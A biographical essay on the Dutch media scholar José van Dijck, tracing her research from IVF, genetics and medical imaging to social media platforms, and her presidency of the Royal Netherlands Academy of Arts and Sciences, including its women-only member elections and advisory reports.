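# José van Dijck: the career and work of a Dutch media scholar

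## Education and early research on medicine in public debate, 1985–2005

José van Dijck (born 1960) is a Dutch scholar of media studies, which examines media, their technologies and their role in culture and society. She is Distinguished University Professor of Media and Digital Society at Utrecht University. Since the 1990s, the university has reserved that title for a small group of professors who are free to choose their own teaching and research and who take part in public debate. She was the first woman to be president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (the Academy, or KNAW), a society of elected scholars that advises the government and runs research institutes, and served from 2015 to 2018. In 2021 the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national research funder, awarded her the Spinoza Prize, the country's highest research award. Utrecht University's *NWO Spinoza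 Prize awarded to media scholar José van Dijck* (2021) describes media studies as a "relatively new discipline" that she helped to shape.

For most of the years between 1987 and 2005, Van Dijck wrote about test-tube babies, genes and X-rays, though she now studies online platforms. In her early work she examined how a technology that alarms people becomes an ordinary part of life, a question that also applies to search engines.

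### From Dutch literature to communication

Van Dijck studied Dutch and general and comparative literature at Utrecht, graduating in 1985, and received a PhD in comparative literature from the University of California, San Diego, in 1992, according to her CV, Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. José van Dijck*. In *What is true?* (2019), an interview for Utrecht University's alumni magazine, she recalled that about half of the 300 first-year students of Dutch in her year ended up in communications or the media because the jobs were there, although hardly any degree programme prepared people for such work. Utrecht University's list of her publications begins with two practical works, a 1987 writing textbook co-written with J. van Oudheusden and a 1988 article on whether American writing programmes were an example to follow.

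In 1987 she went to San Diego to take a doctorate in literature. She found that the university had a very good communications department, and was drawn to the discipline, which was still fairly new in the Netherlands. Her doctorate remained in literature, but her thesis, *Discontinuous Discourses: Mapping the Public Debate on New Reproductive Technologies, 1978–1991*, dealt with the debate over in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, and the techniques that developed around it, such as egg donation. The first birth after IVF was in 1978. Grants from the Fulbright programme and the American Association of University Women paid for part of her graduate and postgraduate work, according to *José van Dijck*, a short biography by Academia Europaea, the European academy that elected her in 2016.

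She was already working at Groningen when she received her doctorate. Academia Europaea lists her as assistant professor of journalism there from 1991 to 1995. At Groningen she wrote about how newsmakers work and edited a book on journalistic ethics with M. L. Snijders. From 1995 to 2001 she was associate professor of visual culture at Maastricht, with a Fulbright stay at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1996 and visits to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech in 2000. She then became a full professor at the University of Amsterdam. Her move from journalism to visual culture matches the change in her books fairly well, since the first is largely about what people wrote and the third about what they saw.

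### How IVF became ordinary

In *Big data, grand challenges* (2016), an essay on digital research in the humanities, Van Dijck recalled that she began her thesis wanting to find out how a public debate on a controversial issue ends in consensus. IVF was a good test case because the controversy was recent and visibly dying down.

American newspapers and magazines had printed far more about IVF than Van Dijck could retrieve on her own before digital archives existed, and radio and television were almost impossible to collect. She found a private archive kept by an institute that had clipped articles on the subject systematically, though not exhaustively, so she worked with a limited set of written texts and interpreted them closely. She concluded that "available data determine the nature of the research question". In 2016 she acknowledged that her analysis in the 1990s had depended on an arbitrary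 sample. For a Dutch version of the study, she would now add television archives and the minutes of parliament.

That recollection describes a smaller project than the one she published. It covers American news media from 1978 to 1985, whereas the thesis title runs to 1991. *Manufacturing Babies and Public Consent* (1995), the book that came out of the thesis, also covers Britain and examines scientific articles and works of fiction alongside newspaper reports. The clippings probably supplied the part on news. This is consistent with a chapter she published in Dutch in 1993, titled "From miracle baby to baby on order" in translation, about the marketing of IVF in the American news media.

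The book combines feminist theory with discourse analysis, the study of how ways of talking about a subject determine who may speak about it and what counts as sensible. Van Dijck followed the debate over IVF through science, journalism and fiction, which she considered the three discourses that do most to spread public meanings. Medical researchers presented IVF as a cure for infertility. Feminists feared that it would deprive women of bodily integrity and a say over reproduction, and some condemned it as exploitation. Ethicists, religious groups and politicians worried about the moral and social consequences.

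The publisher's description shows how much opinion had changed. Around 1978, the mere idea of conception outside the womb prompted science-fiction fantasies and alarm. By the early 1990s, clinics were producing thousands of babies a year, and disputes were about unusual cases. People argued more about who might use IVF and how than about whether anyone should. At Christmas 1993, a 59-year-old British woman gave birth to twins, and in the same week a black woman in Italy had a white child from a donated egg.

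Van Dijck calls public consent to IVF "manufactured", which implies that people accepted the treatment because of whose version of it newspapers and novels passed on. Another explanation is that the treatment worked and healthy children won people over. Both may be true, and they are hard to separate by studying texts, because most of the public also learned about the healthy children from the news.

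### The gene as code, bug and map

In her second book, *ImagEnation: Popular Images of Genetics* (1998), Van Dijck asked a similar question about genetics from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. The title combines "images" and "imagination". Cecilia Åsberg asked her what it meant in *Populære billeder af genetik* (2002), an interview for a Danish journal of gender research. Van Dijck answered that she wanted to cover verbal metaphors, icons such as the double helix, and photographs of genes and geneticists, as well as the fantasies and desires that often prompt scientific work.

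Stine Jensen points out in a summary of Van Dijck (1998) that it traces the history of genetics through a series of conflicting images. Histories of genetics tend to follow a series of discoveries instead. Van Dijck covered four periods: the "new biology" of the 1950s and 1960s, the DNA debate of the 1970s, the biotechnology of the 1980s and the Human Genome Project of the 1990s. For each period, she asked who made the images and for whom, what longing or fear they expressed, and why some caught on.

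Cloning is a good example of this. Genetics had a bad name because of eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists began to call the gene a "code" or a "language", partly, Jensen notes, to distance the field from that history. The words sound technical and harmless, but a code can also be copied, and Van Dijck told Åsberg that "carbon-copy humans" are among the themes that keep coming back in popular stories about genes.

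In the fifties and sixties, reporters took little interest in genetics, and those who covered it were distant and cautious. In the seventies they turned critical and warned of eugenics and of organisms escaping into the environment. Environmental activists depicted such an organism as a monstrous "bug" that gets out of the laboratory. The fear of eugenics also appeared in fiction. In Ira Levin's bestselling novel *The Boys from Brazil* (1976), the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele produces a set of boys cloned from Hitler. The novel again linked genetics with the Nazis, despite whatever scientists had gained by talking about codes.

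Stories about human cloning were already familiar when researchers in Scotland presented the sheep Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. *ImagEnation* ends just before Dolly, but Van Dijck wrote about the sheep separately and discussed it with Åsberg. She said the birth revived the cloning tales of the seventies, but cloning no longer belonged to science fiction and had come much closer to home. By 2002 an Italian doctor, Severino Antinori, was claiming a cloned human baby without offering evidence, and Van Dijck observed that everyone was prepared for the first human clone, although the expectation was still unrealistic. A laboratory result about a sheep thus reached the public as news about copying people. Journalists added the excitement, but the idea of what cloning was for came largely from novels and films.

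Van Dijck told Åsberg that such stories have a definite impact on public opinion. How far close reading supports this claim is open to argument. It can show that the same images appear in research journals, newspapers and thrillers, and in what order, but finding out whether readers believed them would require asking readers.

Åsberg's own summary stresses another finding, that the technology changed enormously while popular images of it hardly changed. Writers on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, kept using the metaphors of the map, the blueprint and the information system, some of which dated from the 1950s. Van Dijck thought these metaphors failed to convey the complexity of genetics, and on the last page she calls on readers to invent better ones. She argues that the public making of images is at least more democratic than the making of scientific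 knowledge. Her appeal is attractive, but forty years of reused metaphors give little reason to expect that it will succeed.

She also did not treat the critics of genetics as a single group. Feminists and environmentalists both had large stakes in any attempt to alter human nature, but their interests did not necessarily coincide. She wanted to study feminist voices in the context of the science and culture of their time. The feminist outrage of the 1980s later became more theoretical but, in her view, no less political.

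The publisher's page for *Imagenation* (1998), as the British edition spells it, quotes the journal *Public Understanding of Science* calling the book "stimulating and helpful". Van Dijck herself was more critical. She had analysed genetics as a theatre, with scripts, staging and a setting, borrowing from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles and the sociologist Erving Goffman. Unlike an analysis of stories, this model was supposed to cover the institutions behind a statement and the way it was performed. When Åsberg raised it, Van Dijck called this "a sensitive point" and said she was not sure that she had succeeded. She was sure that she had failed to include actual images, above all film and television, in a book about images.

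### Looking through the body

Van Dijck's *The Transparent Body* came out in Dutch in 2001 and in English, from the University of Washington Press, in 2005. She had published parts of it throughout her Maastricht years, on digital cadavers, the visible fetus, preserved corpses and the surgeon's camera.

In *The Transparent Body*, Van Dijck (2005) argues that machines for looking into the body give material form to collective desires and fantasies, the most pervasive of which is transparency, the wish for a body that hides nothing. Each chapter after the first covers one technique, from films of operations and the touring exhibition *Bodyworlds*, which displays corpses preserved in plastic, to endoscopy (a camera inside the body), X-rays, ultrasound and the digitised cadavers that anatomy students dissect on a screen.

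In a review of *The Transparent Body*, Jan Baetens writes that its chapters combine the history of a technique, a close reading of one well-chosen case and a political reflection on how people now interpret the technique, though not always in that order. For X-rays the case is Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*, a novel set in a sanatorium, whose hero keeps an X-ray picture of the woman he loves as a memento. For endoscopy it is *Fantastic Voyage*, a film in which a shrunken crew steers a submarine through a patient's bloodstream. In both, a medical image or view takes on meaning outside medicine, and Van Dijck claims that the culture outside medicine also influences medicine. Baetens connects this with the social construction of technology, an approach he finds in all three books. Its adherents hold that social groups, through their interests and interpretations, help to decide what a technology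 becomes.

Van Dijck later compared digital research in the humanities to medical scanning, arguing that new instruments add to the old ones and that their results still need interpretation. In 2016, referring back to this book, she wrote that the MRI scanner let physicians see inside the body in three dimensions but did not make the X-ray, the CT scan or ultrasound unnecessary, since each allowed a different diagnosis. She added that specialists needed years of comparing and adjusting before they could interpret what they saw.

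Anna Mostovaia, in a review whose abstract Monash University posted in 2017, finds the book interesting for its account of how medical imaging became a psychological and social event and changed how people live through pregnancy, illness and death. Baetens is warmer. He praises the book's sense of history, its clarity and an elegance of style "too rare in current scholarship", and he raises no objections. However, he already knew the project, having co-edited the 2000 volume in which Van Dijck published an early essay on endoscopy.

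## Amsterdam: department chair, dean and historian of social media, 2001–2015

Van Dijck came to the University of Amsterdam as professor of television, media and culture, a chair she held from 1 May 2001 to 1 January 2017, according to *prof. dr. J.F.T.M. van Dijck, 1960*, her entry in the university's register of professors. In her inaugural lecture, on 11 April 2002, she discussed television in an age when anyone can manipulate images digitally. She recalled in Computer Weekly's *Dutch scientist receives top award for work on digital media’s effect* that this was "very progressive back then", because nobody thought television would ever be part of the digital environment. That was an exaggeration, since Nicholas Negroponte had predicted in *Being Digital* (1995) that television and computers would merge, but few professors of television were working on the subject.

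### Running a department and a faculty

She chaired the Department of Media Studies from 2002 and was dean of the Faculty of Humanities from 2008. Sources disagree about when she left each post. The University of Amsterdam (2015), in its notice of her election as president of the Academy, gives 2007 for the chairmanship and 2011 for the deanship. It was her employer, so its dates are probably the most reliable. Her CV at Utrecht University gives 2006 and 2012. Academia Europaea lists her as vice-dean in 2006 and 2007, so she may have handed over some of the department's business before she formally stepped down as chair. The two dates for the end of her deanship may be only weeks apart, because Frank van Vree took over as dean in 2012.

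She and Van Vree also laid the foundations of media studies and the journalism programme at Amsterdam together, according to the University of Liège's *New visiting professor Frank van Vree*. By 2008 a fifth of the university's humanities students were choosing media studies, according to an interview with Van Dijck in *Sustainable Humanities* (2009), a report by the Committee on the National Plan for the Future of the Humanities, commissioned by the education ministry. She said that five years earlier her department had struggled to raise any money beyond its basic government funding, but that NWO grants now let her offer many graduates PhD positions.

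Other departments in her faculty were losing students. In May 2008, a few months into her deanship, the university announced a plan to broaden its small, specialised language courses so that students from other programmes could join them. According to *Moeilijke tijden voor talenstudies* ("Hard times for language studies"), a Dutch magazine article from that year, a former student, Erik Schoonhoven, and a language student, Jonathan Oudendijk, set up a protest website, the novelists Hella Haasse and Arthur Japin supported them, and the university withdrew the plan. The financial problem remained. It is unclear how much of the plan was Van Dijck's own, though in the interview she described the shift from specialised to general programmes without regret and called herself more or less an example of it.

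She did defend the small disciplines on research money. She argued that NWO judged the humanities by the norms of the exact sciences, where large teams publish journal articles, and that this put scholars who edit texts alone at a disadvantage. She thought at least 80% of the money for large-scale research went to the sciences, and that a humanities lecturer had about 21 students while a scientist might have one, but added "please don't quote me on the exact figures". The Committee on the National Plan for the Future of the Humanities reported that research effort at Dutch universities had grown over ten years by 23% overall and by 7% in the humanities.

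Van Dijck said that as dean she wanted to change the training of schoolteachers. Universities had left this to teacher training colleges, and she wanted it to become normal again for teachers to write a PhD while teaching. There was no funding for this at the time, and it is not clear what came of the idea.

After her deanship, van Dijck directed the Netherlands Research School for Media Studies (RMeS) from 2011 to 2015. She had co-founded the school, a national network through which PhD candidates from different universities take courses together. At one two-day event in Nijmegen, according to the programme (RMeS, 2014), up to 25 PhD candidates presented papers on subjects from talk shows to early amateur film, and each received comments from another participant. Van Dijck chaired several sessions and co-taught a workshop on explaining the value of one's research to people outside the university,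 which grant applications increasingly required.

### CLARIAH

The largest project of her Amsterdam years was CLARIAH, the Common Lab Research Infrastructure for the Arts and Humanities, a set of shared digital collections and search tools for Dutch researchers. NWO gave the consortium a million euros in 2012 and a further 12 million on 1 July 2014. Linguists, social and economic historians and media scholars led the work. Van Dijck was one of four Amsterdam researchers who represented media studies, with Julia Noordegraaf and the computer scientists Maarten de Rijke and Cees Snoek. The University of Amsterdam credits her with a "key role" in founding the consortium, and she was a co-applicant for the grant. CLARIAH's *12 million euros for digital infrastructure for the Humanities* (2014) names the historian Lex Heerma van Voss as coordinator.

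CLARIAH was meant to spare researchers the trouble Van Dijck had collecting material for her thesis on IVF. Noordegraaf described a search engine, developed with the first grant, that would cover radio and television programmes, tweets, online newspapers and blogs together and over time. Researchers could use it to trace who dominated a public debate.

The consortium also had to explain why computer scientists could not do this alone. CLARIAH (2014) argues that data about culture are full of noise. A text may be ironic, an image ambiguous, and even poverty figures need interpretation. Computer scientists are good at designing search algorithms, and humanities scholars at interpreting what people mean.

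Huygens ING's *NWO awards 13.8 million euro to CLARIAH PLUS* (2018) reports a second large grant from NWO, in a round in which no other national infrastructure from the humanities or social sciences received money. In 2024 the partners founded a permanent organisation, CLARIAH-NL. Continued funding and a permanent organisation do not prove that researchers find the tools convenient, however. The digital historian Melvin Wevers argues that good infrastructure should be invisible, and that scholars should be able to use their own methods on the collections without having to learn "CLARIAH tools" as a separate skill.

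### From television to the shoebox

Between her lecture on television and her books on social media, Van Dijck wrote *Mediated Memories in the Digital Age* (2007). It deals with the diaries, photographs, recorded music and home videos that people keep, and with what happens to them when they become digital files.

Van Dijck argues that people remember with and through media, and that by choosing what to record, keep and show, they work out who they are in relation to others. She rejects the common view that memory is in the head and a photograph is a copy of it, or a crutch that slowly replaces it. Her term "mediated memories" covers both the objects and the activity of remembering through them. One of her cases is the Top 2000, an annual Dutch radio chart for which listeners vote and send in the stories they attach to songs. The stories are private but rely on songs that everyone knows,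 so personal and collective memory depend on each other.

Digital cameras changed why people take pictures. In the 2008 interview she said that when her students took photographs with their phones and sent them straight to friends, the main purpose was now to communicate, not to record. People were also editing their past more freely, for example by adding palm trees to a beach that had none. She admitted this was not entirely new, because people had always cut former lovers out of photographs with scissors. Her evidence was mostly what she saw around her, and her contrast between communicating and recording is probably too neat, since a picture sent to a friend can still become a keepsake.

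She was aware of this last possibility, which is the more interesting part of the argument. American soldiers at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq photographed the prisoners they abused and shared the pictures much like holiday snaps. In 2004 the pictures reached the press and became evidence. Once a photograph circulates, the person who took it no longer decides how it will be used. People used to keep their photographs in shoeboxes they owned, but by 2007 millions were putting their pictures and videos on websites owned by companies.

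### "Users like you?"

Enthusiasm for those websites was high at the time. *Time* had named "You" its person of the year for 2006, in honour of everyone who was filling YouTube, Wikipedia and MySpace with content. In *Users like you?* (2009), an article in *Media, Culture & Society*, Van Dijck asked what this "you" was doing. She argued that scholars in different disciplines had each described one aspect of the user and taken it for the whole.

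Cultural theorists saw the web user as a participant, a former television viewer who could now respond. Business writers saw a producer, an amateur whose videos and reviews had commercial value but who was seldom paid. Van Dijck accepted both descriptions within limits and added that the user is also a source of data. Watching a clip takes no creativity, but it gives the site information about the viewer's tastes, often without the viewer's awareness, and the site can use that information to sell advertising.

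Her example was YouTube, which Google bought in October 2006 for $1.6 billion, when the site was hugely popular but losing money. In a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Theorizing Agency in User-Generated Content*, Van Dijck points out that Google cannot have wanted the technology, because its own Google Video already ran on better software. The main thing worth paying for was therefore YouTube's users.

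She also doubted that most users created much. According to a rule of thumb at the time, out of a hundred people online, one would make something, ten would comment on it or improve it, and 89 would just look. Henry Jenkins, the best-known theorist of participation, later argued with Sam Ford and Joshua Green in *Spreadable Media* (2013) that people who pass on a clip or discuss it are also taking part. This is a reasonable objection to calling them passive, but it makes little difference to her point about data, which the company collects either way.

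### The six elements of a platform

*The Culture of Connectivity: A Critical History of Social Media* (2013) extends this analysis from the user to the whole service. Van Dijck uses the word "platform" for an online service that connects users, companies and institutions and organises their exchanges through data and algorithms. She insists that a platform is a mediator rather than a go-between because it shapes what people do on it, although the word suggests a flat surface on which they do as they like.

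She analyzes platforms by combining two approaches whose scholars often ignore each other. She takes the idea that people and technical objects shape each other from actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop. Its adherents tend to say little about who owns the objects, so she adds political economy, the study of ownership and power in an industry. Her model has six elements. It treats a platform as a cultural and technical construct made up of technology, users and content, and as an economic structure made up of ownership, governance (the rules and how the company enforces them) and business model.

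YouTube's early history includes all six:

- Technology: The site made it easy to upload a video and play it in an ordinary browser. Search, rankings and recommendations then determined which videos people were likely to find.
- Users: The slogan was "Broadcast Yourself", but far more people watched than uploaded, and a few of those who uploaded became professionals.
- Content: Short home-made clips appeared beside fragments of television programmes and music videos, many of them copied without permission.
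- Ownership: Three founders sold the site to Google, which already dominated search and online advertising.
- Governance: The media company Viacom sued for a billion dollars in 2007 over copied programmes. In the same year Google introduced Content ID, a system that compares uploads with files supplied by rights holders.
- Business model: Google sold advertising around the videos and shared the income with selected makers. In 2011 it committed about $100 million to channels with original, mostly professional programmes.

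The model is useful for tracing the links between its elements. Content ID, for example, is a technology that enforces a rule. It is also part of the business model, because a rights holder can leave a copied clip online and collect the advertising income. Van Dijck, who had lectured on television's digital future at the start of the decade, concludes that YouTube began as an alternative to television and became closely tied to the television industry.

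The other four histories follow the same plan. In the history of Facebook, she examines the word "sharing". Users understand it as telling friends something, but for the company it also means passing users' data to other businesses. Twitter presented itself as a neutral carrier of messages, but its algorithms picked the "trending" topics and, from 2010, advertisers could pay for prominence. Flickr began as a community of keen photographers. Yahoo bought it in 2005 and never decided whether it was a community or a business, and many early members resented having to sign in with a Yahoo account.

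Wikipedia is the exception, as a non-profit organisation owns it and it carries no advertising. In van Dijck's account, some people's edits count more than others'. The site has a hierarchy of administrators, software robots that do much of the routine editing, and a rule of neutrality that in practice means consensus among editors. It also depends on commercial platforms, above all Google, which sends it many of its readers.

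### Connectedness and connectivity

The book's title refers to a distinction between connectedness and connectivity, both of which companies call "social". Connectedness is the relation between people, such as a friendship or a shared interest. Connectivity is the automated linking of people to other people, things and advertisements, which a company can measure and sell. Pressing Facebook's "like" button under a friend's holiday picture keeps up the friendship and also gives Facebook a data point about both people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, spoke of making the web more social, but Van Dijck argued that this really meant "making sociality technical".

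She argues that the two become hard to separate, because the software suggests whom to befriend and rewards what is easy to count, and people adjust. She does not claim that the friendship is fake. She had described a similar change in her work on IVF and genetics, where something strange became ordinary within a few years. In 2004 few people would have announced their moods to several hundred acquaintances, but by 2012 it was unremarkable.

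The evidence is weakest on how much people adjust. Van Dijck worked largely from company statements, terms of service, press reports and other scholars' research. Users appear mainly when they protest against a new feature, and those who complain in public are not typical. Her early books had the same problem, because she inferred the public's views from texts. She does at least distinguish the use that designers build into a system from what people do with it, so readers can see where the evidence is missing.

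Another objection is that the model lists six elements to examine but doesn't rank their importance. In the four commercial histories, the owner's need for income usually outweighs the other elements, which suggests a simpler theory than one with six equal elements. Wikipedia supports that theory, but it is a single case. Twitter's later history also fits. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, its rules, staff and way of making money changed within months, and the technology and users had to change in response. Still, the six elements make this sequence easier to describe.

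All five platforms are also American, although Chinese services such as Weibo already had hundreds of millions of users in 2013. A site-by-site history has little room for how platforms affect schools, newspapers or hospitals. Van Dijck began to address this the same year in "Understanding Social Media Logic", an article written with her Amsterdam colleague Thomas Poell. They argued that social media habits, such as ranking by popularity and turning behaviour into data, were spreading into other institutions. In "Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook" (2018), Jean-Christophe Plantin and colleagues made the related argument that the largest platforms had come to resemble infrastructure, like railways or the electricity grid, and that scholars should study them as such. Van Dijck addressed the subject more fully in *The Platform Society* (2018), written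 with Poell and Martijn de Waal, which examines whole sectors instead of single sites.

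## President of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2015–2018

Van Dijck had been a member of the Academy since 2010 when she became its president on 18 May 2015. The presidency took three days a week, according to *Ms. José van Dijck*, a biographical note by the Dutch consumer and markets regulator (ACM), and she continued her research alongside it. The Dutch forerunner of *The Platform Society* came out in late 2016, during her term. She moved from Amsterdam to Utrecht in January 2017 while still president.

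### What the president does

The president chairs the Academy's Board and represents the Academy in public. *Wetenschap verbindt* (2016) ("Science connects"), the Academy's strategic agenda for 2016 to 2020, lists three tasks for the Academy: giving advice, running research institutes (fifteen at the time), and providing a forum for scholars and artists. The Academy has a main society of just over 500 members, as well as a Young Academy and a Society of Arts, each with fifty members and its own agenda. Members of the main society hold their seats for life and mostly work elsewhere, so a president has to persuade them more than direct them.

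The Board and members select a president for three years. They announced their choice of Van Dijck on 4 March 2015. The University of Amsterdam quotes a committee that praised her international reputation, her administrative experience and her "sparkling eloquence". She succeeded Hans Clevers, who wanted to give all his time to his research as a doctor and geneticist. NWO-I's *Wim van Saarloos to become vice president KNAW* announced that her successor, the theoretical physicist Van Saarloos, would be vice-president from 1 September 2016 and president from 1 June 2018. The two therefore worked together for 21 months before the handover.

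In 2015 Van Dijck said she wanted to work with all the members to open the doors of the Trippenhuis, the Academy's seventeenth-century building in Amsterdam, "even wider". In its strategic agenda, the Academy set more specific goals for 2020. It wanted policymakers in The Hague to find scientific knowledge more easily, and it wanted to play a pivotal role between science and public broadcasting. The Academy also admitted that its three tasks were still too separate and that more members could take an active part.

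In October 2016 the feminist magazine *Opzij* named Van Dijck the most influential woman in the Netherlands, ahead of the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis. According to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam professor is most influential Dutch woman in latest Opzij ranking*, the magazine had begun to consider how women used their power as well as how much they had. The jury called her presidency a big step in a "male bastion". Athena's Angels, four women professors who campaign for women in Dutch science, report that the jury also credited her with bringing science closer to society, partly through the National Research Agenda, for which citizens and scholars had submitted 12,000 questions. Van Dijck replied that she represented the country's academics and that they deserved the honour. A month later, the Academy announced the plan that made her presidency known abroad.

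### Elections for women only

On 11 November 2016 the Academy announced two extra election rounds in which only women could stand, for ten places in 2017 and six in 2018. It had 556 members at the time, 87% of them men. The rounds marked the centenary of the inaugural lecture that the plant pathologist Johanna Westerdijk, the first female professor in the Netherlands, gave at Utrecht on 10 February 1917.

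The Academy's record was not as poor as the 87% suggests. Athena's Angels' *KNAW increases number of female members* (2016) reports that women made up 24% of members under 65, compared with 17.1% of Dutch professors. Much of the imbalance therefore came from earlier elections and would shrink slowly, because membership is for life. The Academy hoped for a "flywheel effect", in which having more women members would make it more likely that someone noticed and nominated other excellent women. This is plausible, because members do much of the nominating.

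It is less clear whose idea the women-only election was. In a 2020 interview with the International Science Council, Van Dijck said that the Netherlands had not historically been progressive about women in academia and that she had wanted to change this "by taking the initiative". But greg65535 writes in *Dutch Science Academy Plans A Women-Only Election*, a summary of a report in *Science*, that two male board members proposed the plan and a 73% majority approved it. Both accounts can be true if she encouraged the proposal or took it up. The decision was the Academy's, and Van Dijck defended it in public.

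The best-known objection came from Marcia McNutt, a geophysicist and the first woman to be president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Athena's Angels' *In bold new step, Dutch science academy holds women-only elections* reproduces part of the *Science* report, in which McNutt said that people might feel the new members had not met the same standards as men, or as women who had come in through the regular process. Van Dijck replied that the process would be "just as rigorous as always". This only partly answers McNutt's concern about perception, since a rigorous process does not stop people from doubting the new members. Van Dijck also argued that the plan would not disadvantage men because the regular rounds would continue.

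Van Dijck told the International Science Council that commenters under the *Science* article called the plan unfair and said it denigrated female academics and dropped quality as a requirement. She was "astounded" by the backlash, which she said came mostly from male colleagues outside the Netherlands. She said the Dutch academic community received the plan well. In the same centenary year, the education minister spent five million euros on 100 extra female professors.

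The Academy announced 26 new members on 16 May 2017, according to *KNAW selects 26 new members* (2017), a notice from LNVH, the Dutch network of women professors. Thirteen were women. Ficheroux pointed out in *Erasmus MC Professor appointed as member of KNAW* that ten of them must have come through the extra round, which left three women and 13 men from the ordinary one. A spokesperson conceded that three was "a relatively small number" and added that the ordinary round two years earlier had produced as many women as men.

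If the 2015 round also had the usual sixteen places, it brought in eight women, only five fewer than in 2017, when there were ten extra places. Nominators may have saved their female candidates for the 2017 special round. But the equal result of 2015 may have been the exception, since women took three of the sixteen places in the regular 2017 round, or 19%, slightly above their share among professors. One round is too few to tell which explanation is right. The Academy hoped to see more women nominated in the regular round the following year.

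The Academy refused to say which ten women had won the extra places, saying it had applied the same criteria to everyone. This was probably a better answer to McNutt than Van Dijck's because nobody could single out the ten, although a sceptic could now suspect any of the thirteen women of having needed an extra place.

The six places for 2018 completed the plan. Its sixteen extra women could raise the female share of the membership only from 13% to about 15%, so any larger increase had to come from the ordinary rounds. The Academy's normal rules now allow such exceptions. KNAW's *How does academy choose its members* describes a check every three years for under-represented disciplines, institutions and groups, after which the general assembly can change the number of places in a given year. Women have also led the Academy again. Ineke Sluiter, one of Athena's Angels, became president in 2020,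 and members later elected the physicist Marileen Dogterom to succeed her.

### The polder model in science

In August 2017 Van Dijck and Van Saarloos published *The Dutch Polder Model in science and research*, an essay on the state of Dutch research, under their own names. The "polder model" is the Dutch habit of settling things by consultation and consensus, which people often trace to the need to work together to keep low-lying land dry. Van Dijck and Van Saarloos argue that this habit, along with short distances, mutual trust and a dislike of hierarchy, helped a small country become a major producer of research.

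Dutch papers were the second most cited in the world on average, after Swiss papers. All thirteen Dutch universities were in the top 200 of the *Times Higher Education* ranking, with a median position of 86th, while the British median was below 300th. Relative to population, Dutch researchers won three times as many European Research Council grants as the European average.

The explanation is harder to establish, because Van Dijck and Van Saarloos compare only the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, France and Denmark, too few countries to separate the effect of a consultative culture from that of good English or a central location. One of their figures also makes the Dutch system look better than it is. Between 2009 and 2015 Dutch research received 74 citations for every million euros of spending, more than in any other country. But that spending includes companies' research and development,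 on which Dutch companies spent 48% less than the OECD average. Companies publish relatively little, so a country where they do little research will look efficient.

The second half of the essay is about university funding. Between 2000 and 2015, student numbers rose by 54%, while direct government funding of universities rose by 12%. In the ministry's formula, the share of that funding meant for research fell from 65% to 50%. Outside grants could not simply make up the shortfall, because many funders expected the university to contribute too, on average 75 cents for each euro it received. A large grant could therefore be "a minor disaster" for a small faculty, which had to cut other research to pay its part. As a former dean, Van Dijck would have known the problem.

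They wanted public and private spending on research to rise steadily from about 2% of national income to at least 3%, and asked the government to encourage companies to set up research foundations, as in Germany and Denmark. They also proposed a "University of the Netherlands", in which the thirteen universities would stay separate but recruit abroad together and help find jobs for researchers' partners. They rejected a "Harvard on the Rhine", a single elite university with extra money.

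According to the preface, the essay came partly out of discussions in the Academy's Board, which makes its status ambiguous. Some of it soon became Academy policy. In January 2018 the Academy itself recommended the University of the Netherlands in *De aantrekkelijkheid van Nederland als onderzoeksland* ("The attractiveness of the Netherlands as a research country"), an advisory report based on the work of a committee under Tanja van der Lippe.

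The committee also corrected the essay on whether the Netherlands was losing researchers. Van Dijck and Van Saarloos had titled a section "Great talent is being lured away", though they granted that firm conclusions were difficult. The committee found that about as many researchers had come to the Netherlands as had left over the previous decade. More than 90% of those with a Vidi or Vici, NWO's large personal grants, stayed after the grant ended. In her foreword, Van Dijck accepted that the worrying picture in the media was not the whole truth, but she shared the committee's concern about money for curiosity-driven research, which researchers considered decisive in choosing where to work.

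### Advice on replication and academic freedom

According to Leiden University's *Five Leiden professors elected to KNAW*, the Academy's advice is written by committees and advisory councils made up largely of its members. Van Dijck did not sit on either of the committees that wrote the two best-known reports of her last year as president.

The report on replication, published on 15 January 2018, responded to a run of failed replications in medicine, the life sciences and psychology. A replication study independently repeats a published study with similar methods and in similar circumstances. Wagenmakers and de Jong (2017) list several large attempts in *KNAW Report Replication Studies*, their presentation of the committee's findings. When psychologists repeated 100 studies, 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A team at the drug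 company Amgen confirmed 11% of 53 landmark studies in cancer research. Economists did better, confirming 11 out of 18 studies.

The main message of KNAW's *Replication studies* is that repeating other people's work should be a normal part of science. The committee, chaired by the public health professor Johan Mackenbach, blamed failed replications on small samples, selective reporting and a system that rewards striking results, though it accepted that even careful research will sometimes fail to replicate. It wanted journals and funders to require preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and method before they start, and wanted funders to pay for more replications. NWO already had a programme for this, but one of the report's authors said in Erasmus Magazine's *Academics should repeat each other's experiments more often* that its budget was far too small.

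The committee let other empirical disciplines decide how far its conclusions applied to them. The 2024 paper *Replication studies in the Netherlands* argues that replication in the humanities is worth trying. Van Dijck's own early work shows why it can be difficult. Another scholar could reread her clippings on IVF, but it is not obvious what would count as getting the same result.

The advice on academic freedom had a political origin. In January 2017 Pieter Duisenberg, an MP for the liberal-conservative VVD, asked the education minister to have the political diversity of Dutch academics investigated. On 7 February parliament adopted a motion by Duisenberg and a colleague, Karin Straus, asking the government to seek the Academy's advice on whether self-censorship and a limited range of perspectives played a role in Dutch science. The minister, Jet Bussemaker, declined, saying that such a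 debate should come from science itself, but the Academy gave its advice anyway.

Van Dijck told the news site ScienceGuide that the debate was "a swamp", but that the motion was not crazy at all and the Academy could do something with it. The KNAW responded formally in March 2018 with *Vrijheid van wetenschapsbeoefening in Nederland* ("Freedom of scientific practice in the Netherlands"), a report from a committee under the Leiden lawyer Nico Schrijver. The committee found no signs of a structural restriction of academic freedom. It declined to count political preferences, which the text of the motion had not called for.

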